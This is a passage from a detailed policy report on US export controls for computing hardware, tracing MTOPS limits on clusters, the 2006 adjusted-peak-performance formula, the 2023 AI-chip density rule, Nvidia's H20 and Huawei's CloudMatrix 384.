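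Another option was to raise the limit to the level that clusters could reach, which GAO estimated at 50,000 to 70,000 MTOPS. In January 2001, a few weeks after GAO's report, President Clinton raised the limit to 85,000. McLoughlin and Fergusson report that Clinton favoured ending the controls for lack of a meaningful standard, but kept them because the law required it.

### Problems that clusters handled badly

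The controls could still matter for work that clusters did poorly. In an August 2000 report to Congress, Clinton argued that a few applications needed traditional supercomputers, but he didn't name them. Members of the Commerce advisory committee and a Defense Department official gave GAO the examples of problems that programmers can't split into parallel parts and battlefield applications that need answers quickly. The traditional machines were vector supercomputers, whose processors apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers and have very fast access to memory.

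American defence researchers had already made a similar substitution. By the late 1990s, they could no longer get state-of-the-art vector machines on the US market, and many had rewritten their programs for computers built from ordinary microprocessors. In a study for the Pentagon, *Survey and Analysis of the National Security High Performance Computing Architectural Requirements*, Games (2001) interviewed users in ten fields, including weather forecasting, armour design and missile defence. He judged that the ordinary processors provided useful capability in all of them except cryptanalysis, the breaking of codes.

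The substitution lowered utilisation. Programs that had used about 50 per cent of a vector supercomputer's rated speed often used 10 per cent or less on the newer machines, so the same work required five times as much rated speed. One global weather model used 40–45 per cent of the rated speed of 6 vector processors, but 10–15 per cent on 60 ordinary ones. Weather and ocean researchers spent three years converting their programs. They failed to convert a wave-forecasting program, and the version they kept for research stopped getting faster at around 24 to 32 processors.

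Games attributes the low utilisation mainly to slow traffic between each processor and its own memory. That loss doesn't necessarily grow with the number of processors, so a buyer can make up for it by buying more of them. Most of the converted programs ran efficiently on more processors as long as the problems also got larger. But some of the machines in the survey had better networks than a Beowulf cluster, so a buyer limited to personal computers would probably have lost more performance. The survey was small, took two weeks and left out the nuclear weapons laboratories. It suggests that the limit still hampered code-breakers and some users with tightly connected problems, but that most military users could manage without vector supercomputers.

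### The formula of 2006

In April 2006, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) replaced MTOPS with adjusted peak performance. The United States and its partners in the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 40 countries that coordinate export controls, had agreed on the new measure in December 2005:

adjusted peak performance = sum over all processors of (weight × peak 64-bit operations per second)

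The weight is 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for all others, which roughly reflects their different utilisation. The unit is the weighted teraflop (WT), a trillion weighted operations per second. The new limit for Tier 3 was 0.75 WT.

The official guide applies the formula to two systems with equally fast AMD processor cores, each with a peak of 0.0052 trillion operations per second. In Cray's XT3 supercomputer, a proprietary network joins the cores, and all of them count:

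1,024 × 0.0052 × 0.3 = 1.6 WT

In a cluster joined by Ethernet, only the four cores inside one computer count:

4 × 0.0052 × 0.3 = 0.006 WT

The second figure stays the same however many computers the cluster contains. A cluster of 256 computers has as many cores as the Cray but a rating below a hundredth of the limit. The Bureau of Industry and Security extended this treatment to other industry-standard networks, including InfiniBand and Myrinet, which were faster than Ethernet. The treatment depended on whether the network was standard or proprietary, which is only loosely related to its speed.

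The new measure left most clusters uncontrolled. The Bureau of Industry and Security said that the 0.75 WT level took account of Chinese clusters already on the list of the world's 500 fastest computers, and that it wanted to focus on vector machines and high-end proprietary systems. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) examined 29 computers that had needed licences since the threshold rose in 2002. Under the new measure, all but one could be exported without a licence to countries such as China, India and Russia. GAO also found that officials had not documented how they arrived at 0.75.

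### PC processors and AI chips

Export limits on whole computers did little to stop clusters because no government could withhold the parts. In 2000, manufacturers expected to make tens of thousands of the latest processors and systems a month. The Commerce Department's *High Performance Computers* (2002) noted that controls were easy to enforce on advanced models that a few companies made in small numbers, but difficult on mass-market goods.

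AI chips are closer to the advanced models. They are expensive, a few companies design the best ones, and production depends on a small number of advanced factories. A cluster builder in 2000 could use the same processors as an American computer maker and gave up only the proprietary network and the vendor's support. A buyer who can't get restricted AI chips also has to accept a weaker processor, because the limit applies to the chip itself. Having few manufacturers doesn't make enforcement easy, though, as the smuggling of chips into China shows.

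The other argument for the old controls was that some programs run badly on many separate processors. This argument is weaker for AI. Meta's utilisation in training Llama 3 was about four times that of many programs in Games's survey, although Meta used far more processors. Running copies of a finished model takes even less communication than training. A per-chip limit on AI hardware therefore depends mainly on keeping the supply of adequate chips small. If chips below the limit were as cheap and plentiful as PC processors were in 2000, the losses from clustering would not deter buyers for long.

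## The US rule of October 2023 against combining many smaller chips

The first American controls on AI chips, in October 2022, required a licence to export a chip to China only if it had both a speed equivalent to a TPP of 4,800 or more and an interconnect bandwidth of at least 600 gigabytes per second. A fast chip with slower links did not need a licence.

Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers two such chips, the A800 and the H800. They kept most of the computing power of the A100 and the H100 but could exchange data with other chips at only 400 gigabytes per second. A buyer therefore needed few extra chips to match a group of H100s. The slower links mainly affected work that requires chips to exchange data constantly, such as tensor parallelism. According to CSET, BIS came to believe that such chips could train AI models nearly as well as the restricted ones.

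### One limit dropped, another added

A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) removed the interconnect criterion and added one for performance density, as it announced in the press release *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023). Under the new rule, a chip needed a licence if it reached either of two limits, whereas the 2022 rule had applied only to chips that reached both of its limits.

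The purpose of the density limit is explicit in the rule's preamble. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that it prevents "the workaround of simply purchasing a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips" that would together be as powerful as restricted ones. (In a reply to a commenter elsewhere in the same document, BIS said that it was keeping the interconnect criterion, but the new legal definition doesn't contain one.)

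The density limit added a restriction on small, efficient chips sold separately. Officials credited it with more than that. Export Compliance Daily's *New China Chip Controls Designed to Target Loopholes, Will Be Continually Updated*, a trade news report, says they told journalists that the limit would cover the A800 and H800 and stop makers from connecting chiplets (small dies) together. But the A800 and H800 had been exempt only because of their slow links, so dropping the interconnect criterion was enough to restrict them, and chiplets in one package had counted as a single device since 2022.

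The thresholds for exports to China were as follows.

| Type of chip | TPP | Performance density | Treatment in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre | 4,800 or more | Any | Licence, usually refused |
| Data-centre | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Licence, usually refused |
| Data-centre | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 | Notification |
| Data-centre | 1,600 to below 4,800 | 3.2 to below 5.92 | Notification |
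| Data-centre | All other combinations | | Free |
| Other | 4,800 or more | Any | Notification |
| Other | Below 4,800 | Any | Free |

"Free" means only that these limits don't apply, since an export can still need a licence for another reason, such as a military buyer.

Exporters had to notify BIS before shipping chips in the notification bands, and BIS had 25 days to let the sale proceed or demand a licence. BIS described these chips as less powerful, but usable for training large AI systems "by a sufficiently well-resourced actor", meaning one that could make up for weaker chips by using more of them. Yet the rule set no quantity at which BIS would object, and a single notification covered every shipment under the same purchase order. BIS expected about 3,000 notifications a year.

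The lighter treatment of other chips spares consumer products, especially graphics cards for games. CSET thinks officials wanted to lower the TPP threshold to 1,600 but saw that this alone would also restrict gaming chips and discontinued data-centre chips. To classify a chip, BIS considers whether it has features specific to data centres, such as a socket for high-bandwidth connections, and whether its maker markets it for data-centre use. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a powerful gaming card, needed only a notification. Because the classification depends on how the maker designs and markets the chip, a buyer who filled a data centre with gaming cards could still benefit from the exemption.

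### Why density

Halving a chip's size halves its TPP but leaves its density unchanged. The A100 has a TPP of 4,992 and a logic die of 826 square millimetres, so its density is about 6.0. Its TPP and density are just above the limits of 4,800 and 5.92, which suggests that BIS based the limits on the A100. A half-size A100 would have a TPP of about 2,500. Under a limit of 4,800 on TPP alone, it would not need a licence, and two of them could do as much computation as one A100. But its density would still be about 6.0, so it would need a licence under the density limit.

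The density limit does not apply to chips with a TPP below 1,600. A chip with a quarter of an A100's performance would have a TPP of about 1,250 and be exempt at any density. So would a chip with a tenth of an H100's performance, at 1,583.

A designer has three main options for making a data-centre chip that needs neither a licence nor a notification. The table compares them with the H100, which has a TPP of about 15,800 and 814 square millimetres of logic.

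| Chip just below the limits | Logic area per chip | Chips to match one H100 | Total logic area |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPP 1,600, at the H100's density | 80 mm² | 10 | 810 mm² |
| TPP 2,400, density 3.2 | 750 mm² | 6.6 | 4,950 mm² |
| TPP 4,800, density 1.6 | 3,000 mm² | 3.3 | 9,900 mm² |

The first option wastes no silicon but needs ten chips to replace each H100, each with its own memory and connections. Replacing 100,000 H100s would take a million of them. The second and third options need fewer chips, but they use six and twelve times as much logic silicon as the H100s they replace. The third chip is also larger than the largest die that standard equipment can print, about 860 square millimetres, so it would need at least four dies. A chip with a total processing performance just below 4,800 could be as small as 811 square millimetres if the exporter was willing to notify BIS and BIS didn't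 object.

The limits thus raise the cost of substitution. It is hard to say by how much, because silicon is only part of an AI system's cost and its price depends on the factory. The limits also do not restrict the number of chips.

Density is also an imperfect proxy for efficiency. CSET notes that makers often reduce a chip's performance during testing and packaging. Disabling some of its arithmetic units lowers its TPP but not its die area, so its density falls too, even though the chip was made with a modern process. Nvidia's later H20 fits just under the 2,400 and 3.2 limits in this way.

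The limits also don't restrict memory or links, which make chips easier to combine. The A800 was fast but had slow links, whereas the best legal chip after October 2023 could be a slow one with fast links. Such a chip offers less computing power but works better as part of a large system. This was an odd tradeoff for a rule against combining chips, although the rule cut computing power per chip far more than the 2022 rule had.

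### Where the adding up stops

Exporters add up the TPP of all the chips on each circuit board because, according to CSET, the export regulations define an "integrated circuit" broadly enough to include several packages bonded to a common board. Four quarter-size A100s on one board would therefore count as one device with a TPP of about 5,000 and need a licence.

The rule would not count four chips together if they were on separate boards, even in the same server. Ten boards, each with a TPP of 1,583, would together match an H100's TPP without reaching any of the chip thresholds. The older entry 4A003 does add up performance across chips, and now applies above 70 weighted teraflops. But it counts 64-bit arithmetic, and AI models mostly use 16 bits or fewer, so a designer could leave out most of the 64-bit circuits.

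BIS knew that its controls left a gap above the level of the circuit board. In the October 2023 rule, it asked for technical ways to stop chips from working together in large numbers and offered to exempt chips that had them. Its example was a set of up to 256 AI chips that could communicate freely with each other but had a limit of 1 gigabyte per second on data going to the outside, coming from it, or both. Each chip would check cryptographic signatures from the others, using keys stored in tamper-proof hardware.

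A limit of this kind would make conventional training across many sets impractically slow. For a model the size of Llama 3, every set would have to receive about 1.6 terabytes in each training step, which takes 27 minutes at 1 gigabyte per second. Meta's whole step took about six seconds. Limiting one direction is enough, because each set must both send and receive. The limit would be less effective against training methods that exchange results much less often, such as those Google DeepMind has developed for distant data centres. It would hardly affect serving users, because 256 chips can generate far less than a gigabyte of text per second.

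The proposal addresses the use of many weaker chips more directly than the density limit does. A government would need to know that the lock worked, but not how many chips a buyer owned. BIS asked what such chips would cost, how soon manufacturers could sell them and who would buy them. It also wanted designs that would be difficult to circumvent.

### A limit on whole supercomputers

US controls already contained one limit on a complete system. Since October 2022, an exporter has needed a licence to supply many kinds of chips and computers if it knows that they will go into a supercomputer in China. The 2023 package extended this to other countries under a US arms embargo. The definition of a supercomputer has three figures:

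- 100 petaflops or more of 64-bit computing power, or
- 200 petaflops or more of 32-bit computing power,
- within a space of 41,600 cubic feet or less.

A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second. The space is about 1,180 cubic metres, roughly a hall 20 metres square and 3 metres high. An H100 is rated at about 67 trillion 32-bit operations per second, so about 3,000 of them reach the second figure, 200 petaflops. With eight chips to a server and four servers to a rack, they fill about 94 racks, which would fit in the hall.

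This control can cover a chip below the performance threshold because the licence requirement depends on the finished system. BIS gave the example of a chip that goes into a server that goes into a supercomputer. One commenter complained that even an ordinary laptop might need a licence if someone used it in a supercomputer.

BIS also dropped the distinction between standard and proprietary networks that had exempted clusters from export controls in 2006. In 2023, it named Ethernet and InfiniBand, both standard networks, as typical links inside a supercomputer, where thousands of processor cores work in parallel in one place. It excluded only computers that communicate over long distances through the internet.

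The definition has weaknesses as a limit on AI fleets. It counts 32-bit and 64-bit speed, so a chip designed mainly for 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic can do much more AI work before its owner reaches the threshold. A buyer can also spread chips over several sites, which has little disadvantage if they run separate copies of a finished model. The rule also depends on what the exporter knows. One commenter warned that an operator could start below the threshold and quietly add equipment from other suppliers later. BIS replied that it expected exporters to examine the information they had, not to collect statements from every computer user in China. It also said it would keep adding organisations with supercomputers to its list of restricted buyers.

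It is unclear whether BIS wanted the limit to apply to commercial AI. It asked the public whether ordinary data centres would increasingly meet the definition, and how it could focus the control on machines that serve foreign governments and leave strictly commercial ones alone. These questions were bound to arise because the petaflop figures are fixed while AI clusters keep growing. Officials had the same problem with the MTOPS limit, but they raised that one every year or two.

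### Renting, and a total in TPP

Chinese companies could also avoid weak chips by renting restricted ones abroad. BIS considered cloud computing a service, which its controls on goods didn't cover. Responding to BIS's request for comments, CSET (2024) advised against new restrictions on American cloud providers. It thought that few Chinese firms rented chips this way and that foreign providers would take over any business the Americans lost. It also thought the 2023 rule had already dealt with the most worrying case, data centres that Chinese companies own abroad. CSET warned that a developer could divide its work among several providers to stay below any threshold on computing power.

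The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted remote access in November 2026. Its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the aim as bringing remote use into line with the limits on physical shipments. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter now needs a licence if it knows that restricted chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP in total to companies headquartered in China or other embargoed countries. That is equivalent to about 760 H100s.

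BIS introduced TPP to judge single chips, but this rule adds it up across all the chips in a data centre. Data centres that share work over a network count together, so an operator can't avoid the limit by splitting one cluster between two buildings. But according to Morrison Foerster, the total is counted per data centre, not per customer. A Chinese company could apparently stay within the limit by renting 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators, much as CSET had warned.

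The rule also applies only to chips that the 2023 thresholds already cover, including those in the notification bands. Weaker chips do not count toward the 12 million, so an operator could rent out any number of them.

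## Nvidia's H20: a chip built to fit under the limit

Within a month of the October 2023 rule, Nvidia had samples of three new data-centre chips for China, the H20, the L20 and the L2. Patel, Nishball and Xie, analysts at SemiAnalysis, had thought the rule closed every loophole. In *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* (2023), they found that the new chips fell just below the rule's limits and that the H20 could generate text more than 20 per cent faster than the restricted H100.

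### Below both limits

Nvidia made the H20 from the H100's die but left it with fewer working arithmetic units. The Institute for Progress, or IFP, a Washington think tank that opposed the sales, gives its speed as 296 trillion 8-bit or 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Both formats lead to the same TPP:

296 × 8 = 148 × 16 = 2,368

Divided by the die's 814 square millimetres, this gives the performance density:

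2,368 ÷ 814 = 2.9

A data-centre chip with a TPP below 2,400 and a density below 3.2 needed neither a licence nor a notification. The H20's TPP is 1.3 per cent below the 2,400 limit. Nvidia could have got about twice the speed from the same die if it had been willing to notify BIS.

The table compares the H20 with the H100. The H20's memory, power and link figures come from TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* (2024), and the H100's power figure comes from Nvidia's datasheet.

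| | H100 | H20 | H20 as a share of H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit speed, trillion operations per second | 1,979 | 296 | 15% |
| TPP | 15,800 | 2,368 | 15% |
| Performance density | 19.4 | 2.9 | 15% |
| Memory, gigabytes | 80 | 96 | 120% |
| Memory bandwidth, terabytes per second | 3.35 | 4.0 | 119% |
| Links to other chips, gigabytes per second | 900 | 900 | 100% |
| Maximum power, watts | 700 | 400 | 57% |

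The rule limited neither memory nor the links between chips, so Nvidia could give the H20 more memory than the H100 and keep the links at full speed. The H800, Nvidia's previous chip for China, had the opposite design, with fast arithmetic and slow links. Chinese companies ended up with both chips, and *Hetu v2* (2025) describes software for training models of 32 and 70 billion weights on clusters that mix them.

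### Replacing 1,000 H100s

The number of H20s needed to replace 1,000 H100s depends on whether the buyer needs computing power or memory bandwidth:

by computing power: 1,000 × 1,979 ÷ 296 ≈ 6,700

by memory bandwidth: 1,000 × 3.35 ÷ 4.0 ≈ 840

The costs below assume $12,000 per H20, IFP's estimate, and $20,000 to $34,000 per H100.

| | 1,000 H100s | 6,700 H20s | 840 H20s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit speed, operations per second | 2.0 × 10¹⁸ | 2.0 × 10¹⁸ | 0.25 × 10¹⁸ |
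| Memory bandwidth, petabytes per second | 3.4 | 27 | 3.4 |
| Servers of eight chips | 125 | 838 | 105 |
| Power for the chips alone | 0.7 MW | 2.7 MW | 0.34 MW |
| Cost of the chips | $20–34 million | $80 million | $10 million |

Matching the H100s' computing power with H20s takes almost four times as much electricity. At 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, the extra 2 megawatts cost about $900,000 a year, far less than the extra $46 million or more for the chips. Matching the H100s' memory bandwidth takes half as much electricity as the H100s use and costs at most half as much.

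Training takes many H20s to replace each H100. A server with eight H20s has only about 1.2 times the rated speed of a single H100, so a training run has to spread over many more servers. The H20's fast links help with traffic inside each server but don't reduce the number of servers that have to exchange gradients or the number of chips that can fail. If H20s fail as often as the chips in Meta's large runs, a conventional run would reach its maximum output at about 90,000 of them. Together they would have the rated speed of about 13,500 H100s, fewer than Meta used for Llama 3. Better recovery software would raise that limit, as it did for Meta.

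In the earlier example of a model with 70 billion weights, the H20 reads the weights from memory in 17.5 milliseconds, compared with 21 for the H100, so it generates each token sooner for a single user. But the H20 takes about 470 milliseconds to read a prompt of 1,000 tokens, while the H100 takes only 71. The 20 per cent advantage that SemiAnalysis reported is close to the difference in memory bandwidth, and it applies only when memory is the bottleneck.

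Serving more users at once reduces the H20's advantage. Each user adds about half a millisecond of arithmetic per token on the H20, so with 37 users the arithmetic takes as long as reading the weights. The H100 reaches that point at nearly 300 users. Memory may run out first, since after loading the weights the H100 has 10 gigabytes left for users' conversations and the H20 has 26.

Models divided into experts suit the H20 better, because each token uses only some of the weights but a batch of users together needs most of them. Liu (2026), in *Think Before You Grid-Search*, analysed a DeepSeek model with 671 billion weights on 16 H20s. An H20 can do 74 operations in the time it takes to read one byte from memory, and an H100 can do about 590. Generating text for 64 users requires only about 11 operations per byte. So when the H20's memory is 80 per cent busy, its arithmetic units are only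 12 per cent busy, and almost all of an H100's extra arithmetic speed would go unused.

The H20 performs less well on real systems than its specifications suggest. *AReaL-Hex* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compared it with the H800, which has the H100's arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth, on reinforcement learning. In this method, a model generates many answers, a program scores them, and training adjusts the model's weights to make good answers more likely. Per dollar of rent, the H20 was 2.72 times as efficient as the H800 at generating answers, but the H800 was 3.12 times as efficient as the H20 at training.

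An H800 rented for $5.28 an hour and an H20 for $1.85. Combined with these prices, the results imply that replacing 1,000 H800s takes about 1,050 H20s for generation and 8,900 for training, instead of 840 and 6,700. The H20s thus lost about a quarter of their expected training speed, even though the models had at most 14 billion weights and the largest all-H20 system had 88 chips. (The paper also reports that five H20s could not match one H800 in training and treats the two as equal on paper. By their rated speeds it takes 6.7 H20s, so five would have fallen short anyway.)

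With 24 H800s for training and 24 H20s for generation, the job ran 1.5 to 2.7 times as fast as on either type of chip alone, for about the same rent. A Chinese company that already had H800s or smuggled H100s could therefore gain more from H20s than you would expect from their TPP.

### How many there are and who uses them

According to IFP, Nvidia produced at least a million H20s in 2024, and by April 2025 about a million were in China. Early in 2025, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered at least $16 billion worth of H20s. At $12,000 each, that is about 1.3 million chips. This is an estimate of orders, and Washington stopped licence-free sales within weeks of the first reports of those orders, so adding it to the first million could overstate how many chips Nvidia delivered.

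A million H20s have the computing power of about 150,000 H100s but the memory bandwidth of 1.2 million. Epoch AI's estimates imply that China had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so a million H20s would make up about 7 per cent of the total. For text generation, their share would be several times larger.

Serving finished models is the H20's best-documented use. Liu describes a cluster of 16 that serves a DeepSeek model, and a similar system that the Chinese company Ant Group built with the research group LMSYS. Liu calculates that one way of dividing the work runs out of memory at about 70 simultaneous long requests, while another on the same chips can hold about 640. In 2026, Tencent recommended the H20-3e, a version of the H20 with more memory, for running its 295-billion-weight Hy3 model on a single server.

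### Tencent's Hunyuan-Large

It is less certain that anyone has trained a large model from scratch on H20s. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) argues that Tencent did so with Hunyuan-Large, a model with 389 billion weights, and claims that Tencent's instructions for the model explicitly say so. The paper concludes that better software can defeat limits on hardware.

Fine-tuning, which means adjusting a finished model with additional examples, took at least 32 H20s in Tencent's tests, or 8 with a lighter method, according to a copy of those instructions on the software index Ecosyste.ms. Tencent also says that operators can run the model on 16 H20s or H800s. It doesn't say in the instructions which chips it used for the original training.

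Gupta and colleagues also looked for clues in Tencent's code, which requires Nvidia software, a 16-bit number format that older Nvidia chips lack, and a type of direct communication that Nvidia reserves for its data-centre products. These requirements rule out gaming cards and AMD's chips, but the A100, H100, H800 and H20 all meet them.

Tencent could have trained Hunyuan-Large on H20s. IFP puts the training at 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations. At the 41 per cent utilisation that Meta achieved with Llama 3, about 11,000 H20s, roughly 1 per cent of those Nvidia made in 2024, could do this in two months. A run nine times as large would take three months on either 10,000 H100s or about 67,000 H20s. If Tencent did train Hunyuan-Large on H20s, that would show that a large company could make up for slower chips at that scale by using more of them, but not that software had removed the need for the extra chips.

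### Gaming and workstation cards

The limits are also looser for gaming graphics cards. Gupta and colleagues cite reports that Chinese companies use Nvidia's RTX 3090 and RTX 4090 for AI. The 4090's TPP is above 4,800, so it is not strictly a sub-threshold chip, but as a gaming card it needed only a notification.

Each of these cards has 24 gigabytes of memory, so at least three are needed to hold the 70-billion-weight model that fits on one H20. Nvidia's driver software also prevents 4090s from exchanging data directly. In June 2024, the start-up Tiny Corp. released a modified driver that removed this restriction. The cards remain better suited to small models and independent experiments than to large training runs.

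Nvidia later designed a chip for China, the RTX Pro 6000D, from its workstation line. Beijing effectively blacklisted the chip, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025).

### From a licence requirement to a halt in sales

In April 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, even though the H20 was within the limits on individual chips. IFP, which had urged BIS to require a licence, says the government relied on the restriction on supplying chips for supercomputers, which is a control on complete systems.

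IFP calculated that about 2,700 H20s reach the supercomputer threshold of 200 petaflops. To stay below it, the three buyers would have had to divide their 1.3 million chips among almost 500 separate clusters. The calculation uses 74 trillion operations per second, the H20's speed in a reduced-precision 32-bit format. Using the chip's ordinary 32-bit speed of 44 trillion raises the limit to about 4,500 chips per cluster, and the buyers would have needed about 290 clusters. Either way, it would be surprising if none of them built a cluster above the threshold.

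The Trump administration reversed its policy that summer. In August, BIS approved sales of the H20 and a comparable AMD chip, the MI308, on condition that the government received 15 per cent of the proceeds. The Congressional Research Service noted possible legal obstacles, because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and a statute bars BIS from charging fees for export licences.

By then, the Chinese government was discouraging purchases. The Information (2025), a technology news site, reported on 12 August that China's internet regulator, citing security concerns, had told companies including ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to suspend orders for Nvidia chips. The Congressional Research Service thought Beijing might be using those concerns to press for technical disclosures and access to better chips.

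Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors in May that the company had a "pretty strong stockpile" of AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's Tencent boasts of 'strong stockpile' of AI GPUs*. In August, he said it had enough chips to train and upgrade its existing models, as Li (2025) reported in *Tencent Says It Has Enough AI Chip Stockpile for Models*. Lau had reason to reassure investors, but the earlier H20 sales had given Chinese companies more than a year to build up stocks.

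In 2026, the United States began to license the H200, which beats the H20 in both arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth. This left little reason to buy an H20 except its price and lower power consumption. On 17 November 2026, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that the company had stopped shipping China licensed chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H20. She gave no reason. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of these chips in China in the quarter to 25 October, but doesn't say how many, if any, were H20s.

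Nvidia may still return to China with another chip designed for that market. According to *Nvidia Plots China Comeback With New AI Chip*, an August 2026 report in The Information, the company planned to ship small batches by the end of the year, and several Chinese customers had already placed orders.

### The case for and against selling the H20

IFP's main argument was that the rules measured the wrong thing. When BIS wrote them, training was the main use of computing power in AI development. By 2025, developers were also generating large amounts of text to produce training data, do reinforcement learning and let models reason at length before answering. The experiments by Yan and colleagues support IFP's argument, because generation is the part of reinforcement learning that H20s do cheaply.

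IFP overstated the chip's power in places. It said the H20 was 20 per cent faster than the H100 at inference, but that is true only for generating text, and the H20 is far slower at reading prompts. It also said the $16 billion order was more than six times the size of Colossus, then the world's largest AI cluster, with 200,000 chips. That comparison is based on the number of chips, but Colossus used the more powerful H100s, so the order had about the same rated computing power as Colossus.

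IFP also argued that Nvidia could not make enough chips to meet demand, so every H20 took factory capacity from a better chip that an American company would have bought. An H20 does use a full H100 die but delivers 15 per cent of the H100's arithmetic speed. The argument is weaker if Nvidia made some H20s from dies with too many defects to sell as H100s.

The developer Anthropic supported the licence requirement in its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), describing it as a way to limit Chinese stockpiling. Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies that were buying the chips.

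Huang argued that the United States should compete for the Chinese market, and told Dwarkesh Patel that giving it up was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). The broader case for sales, as the Congressional Research Service describes it, is that they bring American companies revenue and may keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, while controls could encourage China to develop its own. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also promoted exports of American AI hardware and software, but to countries that join an American alliance.

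The disagreement is largely about whether H20s replace Chinese chips or add to them. IFP expected them to add, because it thought Huawei could make only about a million Ascend 910Cs from its stockpiled parts. It also considered the H20 much better than the 910C for inference. The 910C is better for training, because it has more than five times the H20's TPP.

Beijing's reluctance to allow imports suggests it thinks American chips take sales from Chinese manufacturers, as Huang assumes. But that reluctance also means Washington cannot keep Chinese companies dependent on Nvidia just by approving licences. If Chinese factories could already sell every chip they made, H20 imports would mostly have increased China's total computing power.

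IFP also proposed two ways to restrict chips like the H20. One was to add a limit on memory bandwidth to those on TPP and density. The other was to control any data-centre chip packaged with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast stacked memory that AI chips use. The United States had restricted exports of HBM to China as a separate component since December 2024, yet each H20 carried 96 gigabytes of it.

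A limit on bandwidth would be harder to design around than a ban on chips packaged with HBM, because it would apply to any type of memory. After the licence requirement, Nvidia said it would develop a chip for China, the B30, with GDDR7, a graphics-card memory, instead of HBM. The ban would not cover that chip. Both proposals would still apply to each chip separately, so a buyer could order a larger number of chips with slower memory.

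## Huawei's CloudMatrix 384: 384 weaker chips in one system

Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with American law, while Huawei has to get as much as it can from its own slower chips. Its 2025 system, the CloudMatrix 384, connects 384 Ascend 910C chips through a very fast network. On paper, it has 1.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, which contains 72 chips of the Blackwell generation, the successor to Hopper. It also uses almost four times as much electricity.

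### The machine

Each Ascend 910C has two identical dies in one package, which share eight stacks of memory. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Huawei combines the chips. Each server holds eight 910Cs, four general-purpose processors (CPUs) and seven switch chips. The 48 servers fill 12 racks, and another four racks contain only switches.

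The system has three separate networks. The main one, the Unified Bus, links every AI chip and CPU to every other, and each AI chip can send 2,800 gigabits per second over it. A second network connects the AI chips to those in other CloudMatrix systems, but at only 400 gigabits per second per chip. The third, ordinary Ethernet, connects the system to storage, management software and users.

Traffic on the Unified Bus passes through two levels of switches. The switches inside each server connect to 112 second-level switches in the separate racks. Each second-level switch has 48 ports, one for every server. The second level can carry as much data as all the servers can send at once, so it doesn't become a bottleneck.

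Fast electrical signals fade after about a metre of copper cable, which is one reason Nvidia fits its 72 chips into a single rack. Huawei's system spans 16 racks, so it needs optical fibre. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, count 6,912 transceivers, the devices that convert electrical signals to light and back. The Unified Bus needs 14 of these 400-gigabit-per-second transceivers per chip, seven at each end of its links, or 5,376 in total. Nvidia announced a similar optical system with 256 H100s in 2022 but never produced it. According to Patel and colleagues, it was too expensive, used too much power and was unreliable because of all the transceivers.

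### Sharing memory and work

In an ordinary cluster, a chip can read memory attached to its own server about ten times as fast as memory in another server. Huawei reports that on the Unified Bus, reading from another server reduces bandwidth by less than 3 per cent and adds less than a microsecond of delay. Software can therefore treat the memory of all 48 servers as one pool.

Any chip in a CloudMatrix can fetch saved data, which helps when a user continues a long conversation. After reading a prompt, the system can save its intermediate results instead of calculating them again for the next message. In an ordinary cluster, the operator tries to send that message to the server that holds the results, even if other servers are less busy. In Huawei's tests, reusing 90 per cent of each prompt made prompt reading 2.28 times as fast. Fetching the saved data over the Unified Bus gave up to 1.52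 times the speed of using Ethernet.

The network also lets many chips work on the same token. In a model divided into experts, each layer sends tokens to the chips that hold the right experts and then collects the results. With 256 dies taking part, sending took 152 microseconds on the CloudMatrix and collecting took 149. On 256 of Nvidia's H800s, connected by a conventional cluster network, sending took 194 microseconds and collecting took 360. However, when the number of dies on the CloudMatrix rose from 8 to 256, the bandwidth that each achieved over the Unified Bus while sending tokens fell by about a quarter.

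The Unified Bus removes much of the delay caused by slow communication between servers for groups of up to 384 chips, but not for the largest training runs. Matching the rated speed of the cluster that trained Llama 3 would take about 54 CloudMatrix systems, which would have to exchange data over the slower second network. At 400 gigabits per second, each chip's link to that network would still be as fast as those of Meta's H100s.

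### The cost in chips and energy

The figures below come from SemiAnalysis, by way of Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*.

| | GB200 NVL72 | CloudMatrix 384 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 72 | 384 | 5.3 |
| 16-bit speed, petaflops | 180 | 300 | 1.7 |
| Memory, terabytes | 13.8 | 49.2 | 3.6 |
| Memory bandwidth, terabytes per second | 576 | 1,229 | 2.1 |
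| Links inside the system, terabits per second | 518 | 1,075 | 2.1 |
| Links to other systems, terabits per second | 29 | 154 | 5.3 |
| Power for the whole system, kilowatts | 145 | 559 | 3.9 |

A 910C performs 780 trillion 16-bit operations per second and a GB200 chip 2,500 trillion, so the Ascend has 31 per cent of the speed. The cost of substitution follows from this:

computing power: 5.3 × 0.31 ≈ 1.7 times as much

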